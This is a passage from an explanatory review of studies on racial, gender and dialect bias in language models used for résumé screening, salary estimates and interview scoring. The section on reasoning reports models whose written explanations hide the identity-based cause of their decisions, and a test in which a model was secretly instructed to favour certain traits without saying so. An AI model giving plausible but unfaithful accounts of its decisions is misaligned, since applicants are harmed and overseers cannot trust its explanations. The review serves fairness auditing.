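| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

No instruction worked reliably. The warning against discrimination in either direction held Mistral's racial gap to 4.1 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15 points. With Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, which was larger than the gaps left by two of the other instructions. An employer could therefore pick an instruction that tests well on one model and get a poor result after switching to another.

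Meta's careers page contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases and repeated the test with the three commercial models, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female applicants.

A more likely explanation for at least part of the effect is that the realistic prompt made the models stricter. When a model advances 90% of the pool, few applicants are borderline enough for a name to change the decision. The three models whose share of advanced applicants fell by more than 30 points all ended up with racial gaps above 8 points. The models may have been equally biased in the simple test but advanced too many applicants for the bias to show.

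The size of the racial gap seems to depend on the content of the prompt as well as on strictness, in ways that nobody can yet predict. When the prompt described General Motors and told the model to accept only the top 10%, Gemma-3 12B advanced 59% of applicants, close to its 54% for Meta, but its racial gap was 5.3 points, about half as large as for Meta.

The study also doesn't show how much the instructions reduced the gap in the simple version, because its data tables include only prompts with an instruction. Gao and colleagues used no such instruction in their simple test and still found racial gaps of at most about 3 points, so there may have been little bias to remove.

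### Whether the model's reasoning reveals the bias

Karvonen and Marks tested whether employers could catch a biased decision by reading the model's explanation. They asked the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. In the conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap, they searched the explanations for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o review them, but found no such references.

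They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers. In 63 cases, the model's decision on a résumé changed with the applicant's apparent identity, which again never appeared in the reasoning. One résumé described a long career in military IT. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model's response described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When it was Todd Baker, the response cited a lack of experience at modern technology companies and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one.

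Asking for reasoning shrank the gaps in the Meta test. Karvonen and Marks write that it eliminated them, but in their data GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants under all four instructions, by nearly 4 points on average. The models also advanced more applicants when they explained their decisions. Gemini's rate, for example, rose from 49% to 87%, so its gap may have disappeared because fewer applicants were borderline.

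Adding the "top 10%" rule brought back racial gaps of about 5 to 8 points, even when the models wrote out their reasoning. The models did not follow the rule very closely. Gemini still advanced nearly half of the applicants, while GPT-4o was much stricter. Under the instruction about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o advanced 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. Although the gap is only 6 points, the impact ratio is 0.5, far below the regulators' threshold of 0.8.

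*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with a partial replication on the same résumé data. It tested seven models that wrote out their reasoning and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly without citing gender or race as a reason. The study counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

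Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's likely ethnicity. In one race-related test, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues also discarded many other significant effects because the models had mentioned them. Reading the reasoning can catch some bias, but reasoning that never mentions race is poor evidence that race had no effect.

### Later tests of anti-bias instructions

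In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. The difference was still 0.14 points after the researchers told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely.

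The instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, with a margin of error from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. It might have removed up to about 40% of the gap, or none of it. Removing the name eliminated almost the whole gap. Because this experiment used scores, a change in strictness can't explain the result as easily as it can in a yes-or-no test.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests two other changes to the prompt, asking the model to reason first and adding a statement in support of diversity. Neither consistently reduced the difference between men and women, and the diversity statement also made the model less likely to hire anyone.

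In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. They wrote each one for eight combinations of race and gender, plus a version that mentioned neither, so they could compare a model's answer with the one it gives when it doesn't know the person's race or gender. They measured answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

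Without any instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's answers differed from its blind answers by 1.34 on average, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 79%. Telling the model not to discriminate reduced the differences between groups but increased the average distance from the blind answers to 2.48. The same instruction increased GPT-4.1's distance from 3.85 to 4.85. Asking the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased the distance further, to 5.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.24 for GPT-4.1.

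Both results can be true because an instruction can change the model's answers for every group. If it makes the model more likely to approve applicants of every race, the gap between groups can close while each decision moves further from the one the model would make without knowing the applicant's race. An audit that reported only the gap would count this as a success, though an employer might think the screening standards had shifted for no good reason.

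Christian and Mazor got better results by letting the model query a fresh copy of itself that was given only a version of the case without race or gender. When the researchers wrote this blind version, GPT-4.1 and Qwen usually accepted the copy's answer, and significant bias disappeared. When the models had to decide whether to query a copy, GPT-4.1 did so in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of the blind versions it wrote. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but someone has to remove every relevant clue.

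### How activation editing works

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender by changing the model's internal representation of the text. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates that list through a series of layers. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. If activations for prompts with White names tend to differ consistently from those for prompts with Black names, researchers can measure that difference and cancel much of it.

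A real state contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method:

1. **Average the states for each group.** Suppose the average is (6, 6) for prompts about White applicants and (0, 2) for prompts about Black applicants.
2. **Find the direction between them.** The difference is (6, 4). Dividing each number by its usual amount of variation, say 2 and 1, gives (3, 4). This stops a number that always varies widely from dominating the result. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, **u** = (0.6, 0.8).
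3. **Find the midpoint.** A state's position along the direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The White average is at 8.4 and the Black average at 1.6, so the midpoint, *b*, is 5.
4. **Move each new state to the midpoint.** A state of (6, 8) is at position 10, which is 5 too high. Subtracting 5 × **u**, or (3, 4), leaves (3, 4), whose position is 5.

In general, for a state **v**, the edited state is:

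**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Now suppose the same résumé with a Black name produces the state (2, 1). Its position along the race direction is 2, so the edit adds 3 × **u** and gives (3.8, 3.4). The two versions of the résumé now have the same position along that direction and are much closer together than before, but they are not identical. The remaining difference lies outside the direction the researchers measured and could still influence the decision.

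Moving states to the midpoint disrupts the model less than moving them to zero. In the example, zero lies below both group averages, so the model would have to work with a state unlike those it normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried the equivalent of moving states to zero in Gemma-3 models, the models stopped giving usable answers.

The researchers calculated one direction for race and another for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and token. They found the directions using the invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, then tested the edits on real résumés. This is a demanding test, because when Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan earlier tried to remove racial information from two smaller models, they cut bias by only about half, and their method worked poorly when the prompt changed.

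### What editing achieved and what it cost

Activation editing reduced the average gap in the realistic tests to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. Mistral's racial gap in the Meta test fell from 11.6 points to 0.6, and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 10.3 to 0.2. The edits also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction.

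The limit of 2.5 points applies to averages over the four instructions, and gaps under individual instructions can be larger. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. These gaps partly cancel out, so the average is 0.7 points in favour of women. Each percentage is based on 222 decisions, so the 5.4-point gap is 12 decisions, and some of the variation is probably due to chance.

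Karvonen and Marks tested the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to see whether the edits had damaged the models more generally. Scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The first two losses are negligible, but the 3.7-point loss might matter to an employer who uses the model for other work.

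Editing a model can also change how many applicants get an interview. In the simple tests, the share advanced changed by less than 2 percentage points, but in the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B's share rose by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Before editing, it advanced about 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards it advanced about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B, which also became more lenient towards both groups.

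Mistral advanced about 34% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants before editing and about 33% of each afterward, which is closer to what one would expect. The correction therefore removed an advantage for Black applicants in Mistral but raised everyone's chances in another model. An employer would have to check the overall interview rate as well as the gap between groups.

Activation editing requires reading and changing a model's internal states while it runs. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and Karvonen and Marks edited only models of this kind. Customers of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini normally send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, so only the developer could apply the edits. Most employers who buy hiring software would have to rely on the vendor or the developer to apply the edits and retest them after every model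 update.

The edits also cover only the concepts someone has chosen to remove. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that the 29 models tested generally favoured female and Black applicants but penalised disabled ones. Removing the directions for race and gender would not necessarily help a disabled applicant. The 2026 experiments on anti-bias instructions did not test activation editing, so the evidence for this version of the method still comes largely from four open models and one set of résumés.

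### Whether the tests can tell good applicants apart

A model that ignored résumés would treat every name the same and pass a simple bias test. Castleman, Shen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (February 2026) by testing whether models can also recognise the better applicant. They collected 186 online job adverts, mostly for technology firms, and added 30 for other occupations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were also among the models tested, wrote résumés that met each advert's requirements. The researchers then made stronger or weaker versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications.

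The researchers also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a résumé and adding different signals of race and gender. In total, they gave nine models 6,809 pairs and let them decline to choose. The right answer was to pick the better applicant when there was one, and to decline when there wasn't. These are some of the results for software engineers:

| Model | Chose the better applicant | Declined although one was better | Declined when applicants were equal |
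|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |

Some of Llama 3.3 70B's apparent fairness reflects a general reluctance to choose. It nearly always declined to choose between equal applicants, so it would look almost perfectly fair in a test that used only such pairs. But it also declined in 26% of the pairs where one applicant was better. Across the wider set of technology jobs, when the applicants differed by a single qualification, it identified the better one about half the time or less.

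Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, almost always identified the better applicant when there was one, but it also picked a winner in most of the equal pairs. In equal pairs of a man and a woman, it chose the woman 42% of the time and the man 27%, and declined to choose in the other 31%. A model can therefore be good at judging qualifications and still favour one gender when qualifications are equal.

When Castleman and colleagues required the models to choose, most chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When only names signaled identity, models wrongly preferred White men in 10% of equal pairs and other groups in 11% to 12%. The gap widened when an award or professional association stated the applicant's identity, with rates of 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the others. Associations for White male professionals are rare, so the models may have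 reacted partly to an unusual line on the résumé.

Castleman and colleagues report that models allowed to decline to choose favoured White software engineers over Black ones. This result is unreliable because the figures for race in that occupation are identical to those for gender, probably due to a copying error. For nurse practitioners, where the two sets of figures differ, GPT-4o-mini chose the Black applicant 42% of the time and the White applicant 21%.

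The study's definition of a better applicant is also debatable. In one pair, the only relevant difference was a phrase about curiosity and passion for technology, and six of the nine models declined to choose. In another, only one applicant listed a degree, but the advert accepted equivalent experience instead. A reasonable recruiter might call either pair a tie. The results are more convincing for larger differences. The models did somewhat worse on real résumés from Reddit than on the invented ones.

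### Checking that a test can detect bias

A test can also find no bias because it isn't sensitive enough. *Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 audit of three models, addresses this with a positive control, which checks that the experiment detects something it should. The models did distinguish between stronger and weaker applicants. The audit then tried to provoke bias by using weaker applicants, a more casual prompt and language about cultural fit.

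Racial and gender bias stayed very small throughout. The models preferred applicants who seemed more experienced, but this preference came mostly from how the résumés were written. The one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. These results are more reassuring than those from a single clean test, because the audit included some conditions that might be expected to expose a hidden preference.

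They also seem to conflict with the gaps of up to 12 points Karvonen and Marks found. Newer models may be less biased, which would fit the clean results Vohra and Ravikiran reported for five recent models. The difference could also come from the wording, because general language about cultural fit differs from several paragraphs from a company's careers page. Running the Meta and General Motors prompts on the newer models would help settle this.

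The positive control shows that the models respond to differences in quality, but not that the audit would detect a racial preference of a given size. A better check is to plant a bias and see whether the test detects it. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by giving Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to favour or penalise certain characteristics without saying so. Their method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly identified the direction of each. It missed the other six because it wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as an open mention of the bias.

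### What a clean result in a simple test can show

A test that finds no gap puts an upper limit on the average gap for that model, prompt and set of applicants. The more pairs the test uses, the lower the limit. In a test with 222 pairs, if changing the name changed 22 decisions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points in either direction. Such a test could miss a gap twice as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. With the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used, the margin would be about 0.4 points at the same rate of changed decisions.

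A larger sample doesn't make the result apply to a stricter employer. Testing a model that advances 95% of applicants shows a lot about who falls into the bottom 5% but almost nothing about who would make the top 10%. Vohra and Ravikiran's result is more informative here because their models advanced 56% of applicants and still showed no clear gap, but a different job advert or company description could change the outcome.

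An employer would learn more from a test that used its own prompt, job adverts and cut-off than from another test of a bare prompt. The test should include pairs in which one applicant is clearly better, and at least one planted bias of a size the employer would want to catch. The employer would also need to repeat the test when the prompt or model changed, since adding a company description turned a gap of less than 1 point into one of 10.

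## Experiments on applications with the names removed

Deleting the name before a model reads an application works well to reduce bias when nothing else reveals who the applicant is. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' test on Japanese résumés, it removed almost all of the gender gap. But most applications contain other clues, such as speaking Tamil, volunteering at a mosque or captaining a netball team, and employers who delete names usually leave these in.

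Two experiments from 2026 produced different results on how much the details left in an application matter after the name is removed. In Singapore, these details changed which applicants the models preferred, while a later Australian experiment found almost no effect on scores. Models also react to how people write and speak, which is much harder to remove than a name.

### How the Singapore experiment worked

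*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 job adverts from Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations. It left out adverts that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé for each advert and gave every candidate a few weaknesses, so that a later change could raise the score as well as lower it.

The researchers then added a section listing languages, club activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of it for men and five for women from each of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and White. One version for Chinese men lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs. One for Malay women lists Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. Each advert had 40 résumés with the section and one without it, for a total of 4,100 across all adverts. The work history, education and skills stayed the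 same.

A model can combine several of these details into a confident guess about someone's ethnicity or gender, even though none of them proves either. Tan and colleagues asked models to guess both from stereotypes. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it, and equals 1 when every guess is right. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. A group of 32 volunteers did about as well once they had seen the whole section.

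To find out which details gave the applicant away, the researchers removed one type at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
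| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

A language was enough to identify an applicant's ethnicity, whereas identifying gender depended on the other details. But the researchers always removed languages last, so the drop to 0.13 came when no clues were left. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether removing only the languages would hide ethnicity.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that removing the name from a résumé often does not hide the applicant's background from a language model. They wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Only the text about community work, activities and interests indicated a background, which was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The nine open-weight models they tested identified the intended background 75.7% of the time.

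Every model guessed correctly every time when the clues were explicit, but accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model, when the clues were subtlest. The near-perfect guesses in Singapore are therefore probably partly due to how stereotyped the added details were, and a real résumé with one ambiguous hobby would reveal less.

### Which groups the models preferred

Tan and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in two settings. In the head-to-head setting, a model compared a résumé with the extra section to the one without it, and could declare a tie. Each pair appeared in both orders. With a tie counted as half a win, the Chinese versions won about 63% of the time, the White versions 60%, the Malay versions 59% and the Indian versions 58%.

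In the other setting, the model scored each résumé on its own, from 1 to 100. The researchers checked how often each group's résumés got the top score for the job. A model that ignored the extra section would give all 41 résumés the same score, so every group would get the top score 100% of the time. The average was about 30%. Most of that shortfall affected every group, since the highest and lowest groups' rates differed by only 6.3 percentage points on average.

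A gap of a few percentage points can still matter when few résumés get the top score. Qwen3-8B gave the top score 11.1% of the time for the average group, and the gap between the best and worst groups was 3.6 percentage points, about a third of that average.

Chinese men ranked highest overall, both when the models scored applicants and when they compared them head to head. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring, but Malay and Indian women ranked above Malay and Indian men in the comparisons. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the differences between groups could still be small.

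Asking for a short rationale before the decision didn't narrow the average gap between the best and worst groups. It rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head setting and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. Tan and colleagues suggest that rationales may amplify bias, but their evidence is weak. The gap grew in nine of the 18 models in the head-to-head setting and in ten of the 18 in the scoring, and shrank in the rest.

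### Whether the comparison was fair

The résumés for all four ethnic groups beat the résumé without the extra section, which makes the win rates hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the fair result because the added details have nothing to do with the job. They left the section out of the comparison résumé because almost any language or hobby would suggest some group. This is sensible, but a résumé without the section also looks less complete.

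Chen and Xiao measured this effect by writing a version of the section with no ethnic clues. When models had to choose, they picked the résumé with this neutral section over one with no section 64.8% of the time. They picked résumés whose section suggested an ethnic background, including Anglo ones, between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having the section at all. In the Singapore results, the differences between groups are more trustworthy than each group's distance from 50%, because every group's résumé was compared with the same shorter one.

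In the Australian experiment, forcing models to choose between a candidate and an Anglo counterpart also produced a large gap. The impact ratio was 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold, but the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Chen and Xiao call the gap spurious, and the models did strongly tend to pick whichever candidate came first. But an employer with one vacancy eventually has to choose, and Rozado's experiment showed that a tiny preference can decide such choices.

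Different models and more stereotyped details might explain the Singapore results. Forced choices don't, because the models there could also declare ties. When Chen and Xiao had models score candidates on a 100-point scale, any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points.

Another possible explanation is that some of the added details are real qualifications. About 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help a waiter or an account manager even if the advert doesn't mention it. A robotics club might suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues point out that Chinese versions had the highest win rate whether jobs were dominated by men, dominated by women or mixed. However, 15 of the 18 models ranked Chinese men first in mixed jobs, but only four did in jobs dominated by women, so the type of job did affect the results.

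The researchers also tested four models on applications where the only addition was a line about languages. The Chinese versions won most often with every model. The gap between the best and worst groups was 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini but only 0.8 for Mistral Small. The number of languages alone doesn't explain this result, because the White versions listed two European languages besides English and still won less often than the Chinese ones.

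This test rules out hobbies as the cause, but it can't distinguish a preference for Mandarin speakers from a preference for Chinese applicants. A version with Chinese hobbies and no Mandarin would help separate the two. The Australian experiment came close to this by giving everyone the same language, and its tiny score differences suggest that language may explain much of the gap in Singapore. This reading is tentative because the two experiments used different countries, models and résumés.

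### Interviews with Indian and UK applicants

An interview transcript reveals more than a list of hobbies because it preserves the applicant's way of speaking. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, who each answered five general interview questions on video. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

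Both models gave the Indian transcripts significantly lower scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. The median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for Indian applicants and from 2.75 to 3.25 for UK applicants. For self-promotion, only GPT-4o showed a significant gap.

After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and how often people hedged or sounded certain, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling. The language measures explained only part of the variation in scores, and they are poor indicators of whether an answer was good.

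Names seemed to matter much less. The researchers took 50 of the Indian transcripts and tested each one with eight names that varied by gender, caste (upper or lower) and region of origin (northern or southern). Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a small effect on hireability and overall impression at first, but the effect was no longer significant in a follow-up comparison. The sample was small, so the test could have missed a slight preference. Names can't explain the gap between the countries, because the models never saw the applicants' real names.

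The two groups of applicants differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to show that the models were biased against Indians. The Indian participants were all students at the researchers' university, aged 18 to 23. The UK participants all spoke English as a first language, and half were 30 or older. Older applicants usually have more work experience, which could explain why the gap was largest for storytelling. The UK group also included more women, and many models score women slightly higher.

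Transcription may have widened the gap, since the software can be less accurate with non-Western accents. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names of people and places, which they had replaced anyway. They did not ask human recruiters to rate the answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects better interviews. A fairer test would compare applicants of the same age and experience, or rewrite the same answers in Indian and British English.

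### Dialect and accent

Dialect experiments come closer to this, because they change how a text is worded but keep its meaning. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

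The researchers inserted each text into a prompt about the person who said it and measured how likely the model was to continue with various job titles. If "professor" was more probable after the standard English version, the model associated that job more strongly with standard English. All the models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. The jobs least associated with the dialect, such as psychologist and economist, mostly required a degree, while those most associated with it included cook and guard.

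When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback appeared to improve these answers but did not clearly change how the models reacted to dialect. Larger models showed stronger dialect prejudice than smaller ones. The experiment used tweets and job associations rather than applications, and the models it tested are now old.

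Newer models still rate writers of African American English as less hireable. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether the writer of a short self-introduction was hireable. The share of "yes" answers was 30.5 percentage points lower on average when the text was in African American English, and it was lower for all 19 models. But in a separate test with short biographies, the same models rated people with Black names as hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White names.

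As Törnberg argues, the contrast suggests that developers have trained models to be careful about names but not about dialect. But the 30-point gap is probably larger than it would be with typical cover letters. It comes from 15 pairs of texts that Törnberg deliberately filled with features of the dialect, and many people who speak it would write more formally to an employer.

The bias also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) tested ten models on a passage in standard German and the same passage in a dialect such as Bavarian. The models had to match the two writers to two jobs, for example psychiatrist and farmworker. GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education about 95% of the time. Because the models had to give the writers different jobs, this figure doesn't measure how often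 someone would lose an interview for using a dialect.

Bui and colleagues tested whether models react to dialect simply as bad spelling by adding random errors to standard German. Most models reacted more negatively to real dialect than to the errors. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that models judged African American English more harshly when they rated both versions of a tweet together than when they rated them separately. Some other Llama models did not show this consistently. If the same happens with applications, ranking candidates would be riskier than scoring them one at a time.

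There is less evidence about accents. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that process speech directly, with a hiring assessment as one of five tasks. In the main accent test, the models heard recordings of speakers of six first languages reading the same English paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hiring assessments differed between accents by an average of 2.3, compared with 12.3 for hobby suggestions. Only one model's hiring assessments differed significantly. All the speakers were non-native, so the test can't show whether foreign accents disadvantage applicants compared with native ones.

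### What redaction removes and what it leaves

Redaction removes any effect of the name itself, whichever group that effect favours. Many recent models slightly favour women or applicants with Black names, so deleting names could lower the chances of the groups that redaction is meant to protect, while leaving a penalty for dialect in place. An employer might still want to redact names so that the decision doesn't depend on them.

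Languages, activities, hobbies and college affiliations remain unless the employer deletes them too. College affiliations were enough to cause racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Software can easily delete a field such as "Languages", but a sentence about organising a temple festival might also describe leadership experience, and deleting the whole section would remove that information along with the clue to the applicant's background. The employer also has to delete the section from every application, because models tend to prefer résumés that include it.

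Word choice in a model-written résumé can reveal the applicant's gender even after the name is removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from identical profiles under different names, then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple statistical program could tell whether the original name was male or female 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The word that best indicated gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. The résumés showed almost no detectable difference between Turkish and German names. Applicants who use a model to write a résumé can avoid these gender differences by leaving their name out of the prompt.

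A model that can guess an applicant's background may not use it in scoring. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, models often identified the background correctly and still gave nearly identical scores. But most models shortlisted every candidate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would screen for a more selective employer. To test whether redaction works, an employer would need to compare decisions for different groups before and after redaction.

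Interviews are the hardest to anonymize because replacing names and cities in a transcript leaves the applicant's grammar and phrasing intact. Removing a dialect would mean rewriting the applicant's answers, and a model doing the rewriting could also change what the applicant had said.

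## Experiments on salary estimates, job suggestions and written assessments

Most of the experiments so far measured a single output, usually a score or a decision on whether to interview someone. Employers also ask models what to pay someone, which jobs would suit them and how to describe them to a colleague, and applicants ask for salary advice. A model can show gender bias on one of these tasks but not on another, and the direction of the bias can also change. Several models rate women's applications slightly higher than identical ones from men but suggest lower salaries for women.

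### Early evidence that the type of output matters

In an early experiment, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, 2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs and salaries for a friend in the United States who had just lost a job. The request called the friend "he" or "she" and mentioned that the friend might have to return to a particular country.

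ChatGPT suggested driving, warehouse and labouring jobs more often for men, by over 20 percentage points in two of the three versions of the request. Both models suggested administrative jobs more often for women. But ChatGPT's salary estimates for men and women were almost equal, so a test of salaries alone would not have shown the difference in job suggestions.

ChatGPT also suggested much lower-paid work for Mexicans. The median salary was $30,000 for Mexican men and $29,000 for Mexican women, compared with $85,000 to $106,000 for the other 18 countries. Salinas and colleagues interpret this as bias against Mexicans. But the median was also low when the request mentioned no country, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. Mentioning any of the other 18 countries therefore raised the salary, perhaps because the request then seemed to describe a foreign professional on a work visa. The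 gap is still a difference by nationality, but a penalty for being Mexican may not explain all of it.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) compared three tasks in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They first told models to take on an identity, such as "female" or "Hispanic", and answer multiple-choice exam questions. Only five of 720 comparisons between identities showed a significant difference, and two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

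The models then judged whether a user's answer to an exam question was correct. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, even when they were wrong.

In the third task, users stated their identity and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were statistically significant, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates. A user who mentions being a refugee may also seem to have less local work experience, so some of these differences could reflect perceived experience as well as group membership.

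The percentages of significant results don't show how much larger the bias was in salary advice. Exam questions have a correct answer, so identity has less room to affect the response than it does in salary requests, where a wide range of figures is reasonable. Sorokovikova and colleagues also used different statistical tests for the two tasks.

### Salary estimates for matched résumés

Keita and colleagues (November 2026) gave models several tasks for the same candidates. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and wrote twelve versions of each, a male and a female one for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the versions differed in:

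- the name and title, such as "Mr." or "Mrs."
- the pronouns after the name
- a passage about affiliations and sometimes languages, which was the same for men and women in each group
- gender-coded wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women

Five models read every résumé version in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior HR expert. The recruiter prompt described someone who often relies on intuition under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias. The expert prompt described someone who uses standardised methods and has training in fairness. In each role, the model estimated a salary under three instructions, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. With five requests per role, two roles, five models and 29,808 résumé versions, the total was 1,490,400 planned requests.

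When the models were told to consider the entire profile, the average salary was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for female versions, or $756 to $2,715. The male versions also had the higher average within each of the six racial and ethnic groups.

Telling the model to base its estimate only on the name widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, although the model still received the whole résumé. The instruction itself could prompt a model to react to gender, so the result based on the entire profile is a better guide to ordinary use.

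Across the five models and three salary instructions, the senior role narrowed the gap in only seven of 15 cases, widened it in two and made no significant difference in six. It affected overall salary estimates more, lowering Mistral's by 9.4% and raising Llama's by 7.2%.

Racial differences were less consistent. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, while Llama gave significantly different salaries in none. These results are hard to interpret because each group had its own passage about affiliations. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the intended group, the models recognised only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American ones.

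All five models are old, first released in 2023 or 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo (which OpenAI has retired), GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and open-mistral-7b. The results are therefore better evidence that outputs can disagree than of the size of the salary gap in current models.

### Whether the name or the wording changed the salary

The male and female versions differed in both name and description, so either could have caused the salary gap. Some descriptions also suggested different levels of seniority. For example, a male version might mention experience as a "board committee chair", while a female version might mention experience as a "team lead".

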